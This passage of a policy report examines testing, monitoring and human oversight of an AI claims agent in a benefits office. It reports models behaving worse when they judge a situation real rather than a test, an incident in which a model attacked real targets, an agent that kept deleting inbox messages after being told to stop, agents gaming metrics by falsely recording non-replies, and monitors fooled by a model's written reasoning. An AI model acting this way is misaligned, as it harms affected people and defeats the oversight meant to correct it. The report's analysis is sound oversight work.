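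The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If no two failures fell on the same claim, only 60% of claims would have no failures. If they all fell on the same few claims, such as those with an unreadable letter, 99% would have none. The success rate per action is 99% in all three cases, so an office learns very little about claims from a vendor who quotes it. The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, and it counts a misfiled letter and a stopped payment as equal failures. An office should therefore test whole claims and count the outcomes that matter.

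Suppose it does this with 300 claims, chosen at random, and finds no serious error. This sounds reassuring. But if the true rate were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

or one in 20. The office can be fairly confident that the rate isn't much above 1%, and it can't say more than that. At 1,000 claims a day, 1% is ten people a day. As a rule of thumb, ruling out an error rate of $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ tests without a single failure.

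| Tests with no serious error | Rate that could still be true | Serious errors in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

The office therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no serious errors, a month's worth of claims, to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one test produces a serious error, the office needs about 47,000 tests in total for the same confidence.

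These figures assume that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the agent will handle in service, that reviewers recognise every serious error, that claims fail independently, and that the agent in service is the same one the office tested. None of these assumptions is safe. For example, a new tax form can cause the same mistake in hundreds of claims in one week, and a sample from last year would not include that form. The same arithmetic applies to a fraud score, but a fraud score usually stays the same for years, so an office can spread the cost of 30,000 tests over a long period.

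Running 30,000 old claims through Claude Fable 5.2 would be affordable, at between $25,500 and $84,000, or 85 cents to $2.80 a claim. Checking the results would be the bigger job, taking 7,500 hours if an official spent 15 minutes on each claim. The office could instead compare the agent's results with the original decisions by computer and have officials check only the disagreements. If 4% of the results disagreed, officials would have 1,200 claims to check, which would take 300 hours, but they would miss any mistake that both the agent and the original caseworker made.

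An agent can also make few errors in a test by doing very little. Bisconti and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is safe only in a trivial sense, and that a low rate of unsafe outcomes is hard to interpret without measuring how well the system does its ordinary work. An agent that referred 290 of the 300 claims to a caseworker would have had only ten chances to go wrong. The office should report both how many claims the agent finished and how many it got wrong.

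### When a model recognises a test

Testing an agent before deployment assumes that it will behave the same way in service. There is some evidence that models don't. In a 2025 study, Anthropic put models in fictional companies where they could do harm, for example by leaking sensitive information to competitors. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If a claims agent did the same, tests before deployment would make it look safer than it is.

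Some evidence from the 2026 incidents suggests that tests may also make an agent look worse than it is, rather than better. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 had taken a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30%. But the two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that treats a situation as unreal may be more careless because nothing in a simulation can get hurt. If this happened in the office's tests, the mistake would be less dangerous than overrating the agent, but it could still lead the office to choose the wrong product.

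What a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show what drives its behaviour. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation as too strong. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Because models differ, an office can't correct its test results by a standard amount.

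The office could measure whether its own agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. It would run the same few hundred old claims twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a banner reading "training environment" and claimants called Jane Sample, and once with those signs removed. If the agent made the same decisions both times, the office could worry less. If the decisions differed, the office would have to rely more on running the agent on live claims without letting its actions take effect, since real claims contain few signs of a test. A capable model might still recognise both versions of the old claims as tests, perhaps because all the dates are two years old, so matching decisions would be encouraging but not conclusive.

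### Testing one agent and running many

An office may well test one agent and then run many. If the agents can see each other's work, they might behave differently than the tested agent did alone, because they could copy each other's shortcuts.

Suppose the benefits office runs 20 agents that share a set of working notes, and judges them by how many claims they close. One agent finds that it can close a claim quickly by recording that the claimant never replied, without opening the post. The other 19 can read about this method in the notes. Each agent might still have passed a test of 3,000 claims when tested alone.

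The other 19 agents might not copy the habit, and running each agent separately, with no shared notes, would remove the obvious way for it to spread. An office that wants its agents to share notes can test for this beforehand. It can run the whole group on old claims, set up as it would be in service, include one agent that cheats, and see whether the others copy it. Neither of OMB's memos mentions such a test, but under the 2024 wording, an agency that planned to run 20 agents together could hardly claim that testing one alone mirrored actual use.

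### Staged release, monitoring and retesting

Defenders of the existing rules have a good reply to most of this. They can say that nobody expected a test before deployment to be conclusive, which is why the rules still apply afterwards. OMB's 2024 memo, for instance, told agencies to expand new features in steps where possible, so that they would have time to notice problems.

Suppose the benefits office starts with 20 live claims a day and has an official check every one. After 15 days it has checked 300. It then handles 200 a day for another 15 days before going to 1,000. If the true rate of serious error is 1%, the agent will probably wrong about three people in the first stage, and the office has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before it expands. If the office started at full volume, the agent would wrong about ten people on the first day. If the rate is 0.1%, the office will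 probably find no serious errors in the first stage but will very likely find at least one in the second. After about two months, the office will have handled 30,000 claims, the number it needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

This works only if someone checks claims even when nobody complains. It also treats the first few hundred claimants as test subjects. If the office runs this stage as an exempt pilot, it does not have to follow the minimum practices during the period when it knows least about its agent.

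Monitoring has to find faults that appear after deployment. Suppose a model update raises the number of wrongly suspended payments from five a day to ten. If the office reviews a random 50 of its 1,000 daily claims, it will need about 32 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. By then, the update will have caused 160 more wrongful suspensions. If the agent suspends 40 payments a day and officials review all of those instead, the share that are wrong will rise from an eighth to a quarter, and the office will probably notice within two days, with fewer reviews. It should still review some random claims, because reviewing suspensions can't reveal people whose applications the agent has wrongly left at the bottom of the queue.

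Developers have had mixed results with monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier hacking incidents and found that the new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. This is another reason for an office to check what happened to the payment instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

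Finding past incidents took Anthropic a lot of work. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one of the four incidents. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out. A benefits office has far fewer people who could run such a search, although it would also have far fewer records to check.

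The current rules seem weakest on retesting, since OMB no longer requires new real-world testing after a significant modification. Agencies can also get new models without a new purchase. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that federal agencies got access to the GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT that already had the government's security authorisation. They got it only weeks after one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. The authorisation covers the product's security, so a benefits office can't use it to judge whether the new model reads wage records as well as the old one did.

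An update can make an agent better as well as worse, as the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation shows. Either way, test results for the old model don't carry over to the new one. If a developer releases a new model every three months and each staged release takes two months, the office has a fully tested agent for about one month in three. The office could avoid this by keeping each model for a year, if its contract allows, but it would then sometimes run an older model with known faults.

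| Measure | What OMB asked for in 2024 | What it asks for now | Evidence that the measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Pilots as the last stage of testing; expansion in steps where possible | Conditions for exempt pilots | Serious faults turn up in the early stages, and few appear first at full volume |
| Monitoring | Detect worse performance and changed effects on rights | Look for adverse impacts where feasible | Reviewers catch deliberately planted errors within days |
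| Retesting after an update | New real-world testing after a significant modification | A schedule and response that the agency chooses | Error rates measured before an update match audited rates after it |

The last kind of evidence would also show more broadly whether tests predict how an agent performs in service. Before each update, the office would record the rate of wrongly stopped payments it expects, based on its tests. Three months later, independent reviewers would measure the actual rate from a sample that included people who hadn't appealed. If the forecasts were usually close, an office could reasonably rely on tests and keep its monitoring light. If the actual rate were often two or three times the forecast, testing before deployment would be useful mainly for rejecting bad agents, and protecting claimants would depend on how quickly someone noticed a mistake.

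No agency seems to have published a comparison of forecasts from tests before deployment with what an agent then did in service. One office with quarterly updates would need more than a year to collect five forecasts. Fifty offices could collect 50 from a single update, but if they all used the same model, one unexpected fault could make most of those forecasts wrong.

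## Whether officials can oversee and stop an agent

The benefits office can't determine from tests before deployment exactly how often its agent will stop the wrong person's payment, so somebody has to catch the mistakes once the agent is in service. Rules on AI usually call this human oversight or human override, which covers four powers. An official can approve an action before the agent carries it out, watch the agent and interrupt it, reverse an action afterwards, or switch the whole system off.

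Monitoring an agent, stopping it and reversing its actions are separate powers, and an office can have one without the others. A manager who can stop an agent may not know when to do so, and a caseworker who can restore a payment may not learn that the agent stopped it until the claimant calls to say she can't pay her rent.

### What the rules require

| Power | OMB's 2024 memo | OMB's 2025 memo | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
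|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | The agency identifies what the AI may not do without a person | Oversight must be "suitable"; no explicit list | Only for biometric identification |
| Watch and interrupt | Ongoing monitoring, and a fail-safe where a person can't step in at once | "Suitable" intervention, and a fail-safe when practicable | People must be able to monitor the system and intervene |
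| Reverse afterwards | Human consideration and remedy, where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | People must be able to override or reverse an output |
| Switch off | Stop using AI whose risks remain unacceptable | Safely discontinue a use that doesn't comply | A stop button or similar, which leaves the system in a safe state |

The American duty to stop applies to an agency's use of AI and doesn't require a control for halting the system. An agency could comply over several weeks without anyone being able to halt the agent immediately.

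European law is more specific about the controls. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and to stay aware of their own automation bias.

Article 14 requires prior approval in only one case. At least two competent people must each confirm a biometric identification before a deployer acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 alone therefore wouldn't require anyone to approve a benefit suspension before it took effect.

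Deployers may also fail to use the controls that providers build. A benefits office, for example, might buy an agent with a well-designed approval screen and never use the screen. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 14 binds providers, who must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer. Deployers must assign competent people with enough authority, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. They must also follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty clearly covers complex oversight arrangements.

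In OMB's memos, a fail-safe is a feature that minimises the risk of significant harm. OMB's example is a safety mechanism that has to act at once, without waiting for someone's approval, to prevent harm. For the claims agent, a fail-safe might be a rule in the payment system that keeps payments going until an official confirms a suspension. This would protect the woman with two employers, but the agency might later demand money back from people it had overpaid.

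### Stopping an agent halfway

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Models do not always follow restrictions, so an office needs a way to stop an agent that works outside the model, such as cancelling the agent's credentials.

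Gardhouse and colleagues see two further problems. First, someone has to specify an automatic kill-switch's trigger in advance, but an agent in a new situation may do harm that nobody anticipated. The office could set its agent to halt after an unusual number of suspensions, but it probably wouldn't think of a trigger for pay slips filed under the wrong heading. Second, a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The office can restore yesterday's version of a claimant's file, but it can't take back a letter that has already been sent.

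Suppose the head of claims stops the agent at noon. Some claimants have just received letters asking for pay slips, and nobody is reading their replies. The payments the agent suspended that morning stay suspended. New claims keep arriving at 1,000 a day, so if the agency has let most of its caseworkers go, 5,000 people will be waiting after five days.

To reach a safe state after stopping this agent, the office would therefore have to pause the deadlines in the agent's letters, recheck the morning's suspensions, and have enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand. Without these measures, the head of claims has a strong reason not to stop the agent, even after seeing evidence that something is wrong.

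### Reviewing 40,000 actions a day

The most thorough form of oversight would be for officials to approve every action. At 30 seconds each, that takes

$$40{,}000 \times 30\ \text{seconds} = 1{,}200{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 333\ \text{hours},$$

or about 42 eight-hour shifts, every day. It comes to 20 minutes per claim. If a caseworker could decide an average claim from scratch in 20 minutes, the agency would save no labour by having the agent. Watching live is no easier, because a single person following the agent through an eight-hour day would see about 1.4 actions a second.

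Thirty seconds is an assumption, and people can go faster. Yan asked 34 people without software backgrounds to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant, and they spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds an action. At that pace the benefits office would need 11 shifts rather than 42. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, and people allowed 40% of these. (One was a harmless call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed. Without it the figure is 32%.)

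The office could review less. The table assumes that the agent sends one letter per claim and suspends 40 payments a day. In the first and last rows, officials spend 30 seconds reviewing each action. In the middle two, they spend 15 minutes on each decision or suspension and 30 seconds on each letter.

| What officials review | Items a day | Hours a day | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 40,000 | 333 | Steps the agent should have taken but didn't |
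| Final decisions | 1,000 | 250 | Evidence the agent never looked for or misfiled |
| Irreversible acts (letters and suspensions) | 1,040 | 18 | Claims left in the queue, and small edits that lead to a wrong decision later |
| A random 1% of actions | 400 | 3 | About 99% of individual mistakes |

Officials who review only an agent's final decisions can't see what the agent left out of the file. Reviewing suspensions has the same weakness unless the official also searches for missing pay slips. With only 40 suspensions a day, the office has time for that search.

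Random samples can help the office estimate the agent's error rate over several weeks, but they give almost no protection to an individual claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped. If the agent wrongly suspends five payments a day, a 1% sample of its actions has about a 5% chance of including any of those suspensions, and a sample of 50 whole claims has a 23% chance.

Even someone who checked all 40,000 actions might not recognise the harmful ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval screens for agents, argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An instruction to suspend a payment looks the same whether the claimant has committed fraud or the agent misfiled her evidence 20 steps earlier. The paper proposes showing the reviewer where the agent got the information it is relying on, in a form that a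 person can read and check. It also cites work by Wang showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes, so the payment system should check that the two match.

### The critique of human oversight

Doubts about human oversight predate AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised October 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do this effectively.

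The studies behind the critique concern narrow tools. Research on automation bias has found people following a machine's advice despite having evidence against it. In London, police officers using live face recognition believed far more of the system's matches than turned out to be right. Judges often overrode risk scores, but their overrides didn't reliably correct the scores' mistakes and sometimes widened racial disparities. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help people notice its errors either.

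Overseers can fail by deferring to the machine when it is wrong and by overriding it when it is right. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants couldn't identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's explanation to the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

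Green's deeper objection is that a policy of human oversight can make a bad system acceptable. An agency that would never let a faulty algorithm decide alone may adopt it once an official is nominally in charge, and can then blame the official when the algorithm does harm. This seems to describe the incentive fairly, though it doesn't follow that every official's oversight is nominal. Some of the experiments also used volunteers with little training and nothing at stake, whereas an experienced caseworker knows what a normal change of jobs looks like.

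Later studies of agents have mostly had similar results. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, a result that looked fine but wasn't (the misfiled pay slip is another example). The researchers recorded what people did and where they looked. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

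Showing people more detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they had a detailed display of the agent's steps. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context but could also lead them to justify relying too much on the agent. Simply showing officials at a benefits office the agent's action log might make them more confident without improving their decisions.

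### How people treat requests for approval

The largest dataset on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, since most were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Plans involve bigger decisions and come up less often, and people have opinions about them that they don't have about routine commands.

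Anthropic also tested this more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An official in the benefits office who spent 30 seconds on each request would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

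Anthropic sells the product that performed best in the test, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also working on other people's code and had nothing of their own to lose. Caseworkers might be more careful when a claimant's rent is at stake, but they would be overseeing an agent all day, every day, which could make them less attentive.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes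 wrong.

This might be sensible for a programmer, who can usually see when a program doesn't work and restore the previous version. An official watching the claims agent sees fewer signs of error, because a wrongly suspended payment looks like a correctly suspended one. Across Anthropic's commercial customers, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, while on the assumptions above 2.6% of the claims agent's actions would be. Anthropic had Claude classify its customers' agents' actions, nearly half of which came from software engineering, and couldn't see reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems.

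Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described setting limits beforehand, following the work as it happened or checking the result, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An office therefore shouldn't treat a caseworker's long run of approvals as evidence that the agent should have more freedom.

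### The dispute over a human in the loop

Will reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff or contract support to do it.

Rojas's conditions for an agency were minimal privileges, continuous monitoring, a really good framework for managing risk, an analysis of the agency's networks and a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. Rojas also wanted vendors to do better and the country to agree on some regulation, citing railways and nuclear energy as precedents.

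Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who disagreed, was also thinking mainly about security. Phogat said AI was already a real threat and compared using it to giving a child a gun, in that "you are still responsible for the consequences".

The staffing arithmetic supports Rojas if a human in the loop means someone who approves every step, because no benefits agency will employ 42 people a day to watch one agent. But Rojas's conditions would do little to protect a claimant. An agency could meet all of them and its agent could still mistake a change of jobs for fraud. The conditions suit the IT work Rojas manages much better than they suit decisions about benefits.

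Phogat is right about responsibility, but an official can be responsible for a decision without being able to prevent a mistake. If an agency gives an official two minutes per claim and then holds that official responsible for the agent's errors, it creates the arrangement Green criticised. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight may cost so much that it removes the reason for using an agent.

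### Review by risk, automated monitors and proof

An office can choose which actions its officials review. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 40 suspensions a day would take ten hours, little more than one person's shift. Safin and Balta suggest staging an agent's writes, so that the agent saves each change as a pending record and the change takes effect later. The claims agent could then keep working, and claimants would still be paid, while its suspensions waited for an official.

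This makes good use of officials' limited attention, but somebody has to rank the risks correctly, and applications that the agent left unread would still never reach an official. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help doesn't solve this either. Safin and Balta warn that overly frequent or vague requests erode people's trust in the system.

Another difficulty is that referring an excessive action to a person prevents it only if the person refuses, and users in Yan's experiment often approved. In one version, a model screened the 18 actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users approved those seven 46% of the time. In another version, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Participants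 reported a strong sense of control in all three versions. They were members of the public managing an imaginary day of email and travel, so the percentages may not apply to trained officials.

Automated monitors don't get tired. Anthropic's check in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic reports in its engineering post that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary internal use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the check would block 160 harmless actions a day at the benefits office, though the agent could often find another way to do the task.

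A monitor of this kind would be good at detecting that the agent was about to delete a thousand files, but much worse at detecting that a suspension was wrong. Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's searches from the main check, partly so that hidden instructions in a document can't influence the check. A monitor built the same way would receive an authorised instruction to suspend a payment but not the wage records behind it. The office could give it the records, but then text in a claimant's letter could manipulate the monitor as well as the agent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

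Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence, preferably from experiments, that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would keep monitoring how often officials overrode the системa and whether they were right. Walter similarly recommends relying on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

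Requiring evidence that oversight catches problems would be a real change, because OMB asks only that oversight be "suitable". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring overseers to interpret outputs correctly and decide when not to use them. Many experiments suggest that people find these tasks hard.

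One objection to requiring proof that officials can catch an agent's mistakes is that agencies have never had to prove this about supervisors who check human caseworkers. Those supervisors surely miss mistakes too, and the fair comparison is with the process the agent replaces. A second objection is that the proof could go out of date. If a new model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, officials may catch a smaller share of them than before, even though fewer claimants are harmed. An agency would need to repeat the test after major updates, and it might be able to do so when it trains and assesses operators, as OMB already requires.

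### A trial of review

A better experiment in a benefits office could build on Anthropic's. Researchers would plant errors in the agent's work and see whether officials stopped them during normal shifts, over months rather than an hour. Officials would know that they were being tested but not when. A second team would know about every planted suspension of benefits and block it before it reached the claimant.

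The errors should include some that are visible in the file, such as a wrong date, and some that aren't, such as a missing pay slip or a search the agent never ran. The trial should randomly assign claims to four kinds of review: final decisions only, suspensions with an independent search, an automated monitor alone, and a monitor that refers cases to an official. For each, the researchers would measure the share of harmful acts stopped, the share of correct acts wrongly blocked and the staff time. They would also need to record whether officials became less careful over the weeks.

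Planted errors have to be rare, or officials will be more alert than usual. Planting one error a day among the suspensions under each kind of review would give 100 errors for each kind after 100 working days. If officials caught 80 of those 100, the true catch rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%, which is precise enough to distinguish working oversight from the 13.6% that Anthropic found.

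If officials caught most of the planted errors, including documents missing from the file, the agency could reasonably count their review as a safeguard. If they caught wrong dates but not missing pay slips, the agency should change how the agent gathers evidence or have officials do their own searches. If they caught few errors of either kind, the agency should stop citing officials' signatures as a reason to let the agent suspend payments.

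## Whether people can refuse, contest or undo what an agent did

Officials will miss some of the agent's mistakes however the benefits office organises their work, and then the claimant may be the only person who can tell that something is wrong. She could ask at the start for a person to handle her claim instead of the agent, or contest the result later. OMB's 2024 memo covered both options, but outside pilots only the duty to let people contest results remains, in a looser form.

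### Refusing the AI

In 2024, OMB told agencies to give people a convenient way to opt out of the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative. The opt-out had to be prominent, readily available and accessible, and OMB considered it most important where people reasonably expected an alternative or would otherwise struggle to get a service.

Agencies didn't have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely against fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or in criminal investigations. Fraudsters, for instance, would presumably opt out. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the duty by showing that an opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency, or that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because caseworkers treated one group worse than the AI did.

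Airport face recognition suits this kind of rule. At a security checkpoint run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a camera photographs the traveller and software compares the photo with the one on her identity document. If she refuses, an officer can compare her face with the document by eye. She encounters the AI at one known point, before it has done anything to her, and the officer can do the check without any of the AI's output.

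This opt-out has outlasted OMB's general duty. According to *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026), travellers could still refuse the scan at the end of November, almost certainly without major repercussions. But the technology is spreading. *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported that the TSA was introducing biometric gates. A bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025 would write the opt-out into law. According to the civil liberties site Papers, Please! (2025), the bill would require the TSA to tell travellers that the photo is voluntary and forbid it from treating those who refuse any worse.

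Many travellers don't seem to know they can opt out of facial recognition at airports. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected accounts from hundreds of travellers over two years. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of them received no spoken notice that they could opt out, and half didn't report seeing a sign. The group's *Comply to Fly?* explains that it invited people to submit a scorecard and told them about the right to opt out, so the sample wasn't random, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. But because these travellers had been told about the right, they had more reason than most to look for a sign, which makes the second figure harder to dismiss.

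Travellers also have to choose without knowing much about the risk. In autumn 2026 the Homeland Security inspector general reported a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' privacy. The detailed findings are classified (Cope and Ladun 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*).

### Opting out of the claims agent

Unlike the camera, the claims agent is not visible to the person it affects. A claimant may first learn of it from the letter asking for pay slips, and if she opts out then, the agent has already done much of the work. A caseworker who takes over the claim starts from the file the agent compiled, including anything it misfiled.

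An applicant may never hear from the agent at all. If it leaves her claim at the bottom of the queue, she receives no decision and no letter, so nothing prompts her to think of refusing. OMB recognises this possibility in the 2025 memo's general discussion of risk, which includes cases where an AI "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action".

An agent can also affect people who have no dealings with the agency. It might look up the wages of a man with the same name as a claimant, or write to her former employer about suspected fraud. The Philadelphia police couldn't have opted out of the test that produced the false tip. OMB's duties can cover such people in principle. OMB explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to public comments, that it had deliberately not defined the memo's scope by who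 might be affected. But these people can't use an opt-out if they don't know about the system.

The exception for AI used solely against fraud wouldn't have covered the whole claims agent, because the agent also decides eligibility. But it could have covered the agent's search of the wage database, because the memo applied to AI functionality and not to entire systems. The woman with two employers could then have refused to let the agent read her letters, but she couldn't have refused the search that led to her suspension.

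Suppose the agency offered a complete opt-out anyway, and a caseworker needed 20 minutes to decide a claim from scratch. If one claimant in ten opted out, or about 100 people a day, the office would need about 33 hours of casework a day, or four caseworkers. If 150 people a day opted out, those four could decide only 96 claims a day. After 30 working days, 1,620 people would be waiting, a delay of about 17 working days. Someone who needs the money for rent would probably choose the agent. The hardship waiver made this worse, because an agency that had let most of its caseworkers go could more easily have shown that an opt-out was a hardship.

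A claimant also can't tell in advance whether opting out would help her. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, opting out raises her risk of an error. If the agent misreads her letter, she finds out only afterwards, when she needs an appeal instead.

### Staff who use AI themselves

Asking for a human may no longer mean that a human does the work. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, cites an official's figure of over 3.4 million AI users across government in May and reports an estimate that the State Department's chatbot saves its staff an average of about two hours a week. Much of this use is harmless, but a claimant who opted out of the agent could get a caseworker who pastes her file into a chatbot and asks for a summary.

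Suppose the agent wrongly suspends five people's payments a day, and all five ask for a human decision. A caseworker who works independently and catches four fifths of these mistakes would leave one person without money. If the caseworker instead relies on an assistant built on the same model as the agent, and the assistant repeats the agent's mistake in four of the five cases, four people could stay without money.

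A ban on all AI in these reviews would be hard to enforce, and it would rule out useful tasks such as searching a long file. A more workable rule might require the caseworker to start from the claimant's own documents and the original databases, and bar them from seeing the agent's summary or recommendation or using any tool that proposes an outcome. The agency would also have to give the caseworker enough time and the authority to decide either way. Otherwise the human alternative would have the same weaknesses as the official oversight that missed the mistake.

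### The European rights

The EU's main rule on this is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 law that is older than the AI Act. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, as it might for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's protection depends a good deal on their country.

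European courts have made it harder for an organisation to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated a number, and the lender could say that it made the decision itself. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, partly because the borrower could otherwise be left without protection.

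Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the deactivations, but the court wasn't convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic. European data protection authorities had similarly said in their 2018 guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

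An agent that suspends payments without human involvement clearly falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. If an official signs whatever the agent drafts, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the draft counts as the decision. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when an official carefully reads a file from which the agent has left out the pay slips. That official draws strongly on the agent's selection of evidence, but not on a recommendation. A court could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to this case, but that ruling concerned a single number, not a system that takes 40 actions in a row.

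Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, in nearly all the areas that Annex III lists. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human helped make, so it is broader in this respect than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. Because it depends on the high-risk category, it probably won't help benefit claimants much before December 2027.

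| What the claimant can get | OMB, 2024 | OMB, 2025 | GDPR | AI Act, for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | Yes | Only through the public inventory | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Yes |
| An explanation | Only where another law requires one | No duty | The logic involved, if the decision is solely automated | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
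| A decision without AI | Where practicable | In pilots, when possible | Yes, outside the exceptions | No |
| Human review afterwards | Where practicable | When appropriate | Under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise national law decides | No |

In February 2025 the Court of Justice also ruled on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which procedure and principles had actually been applied to their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

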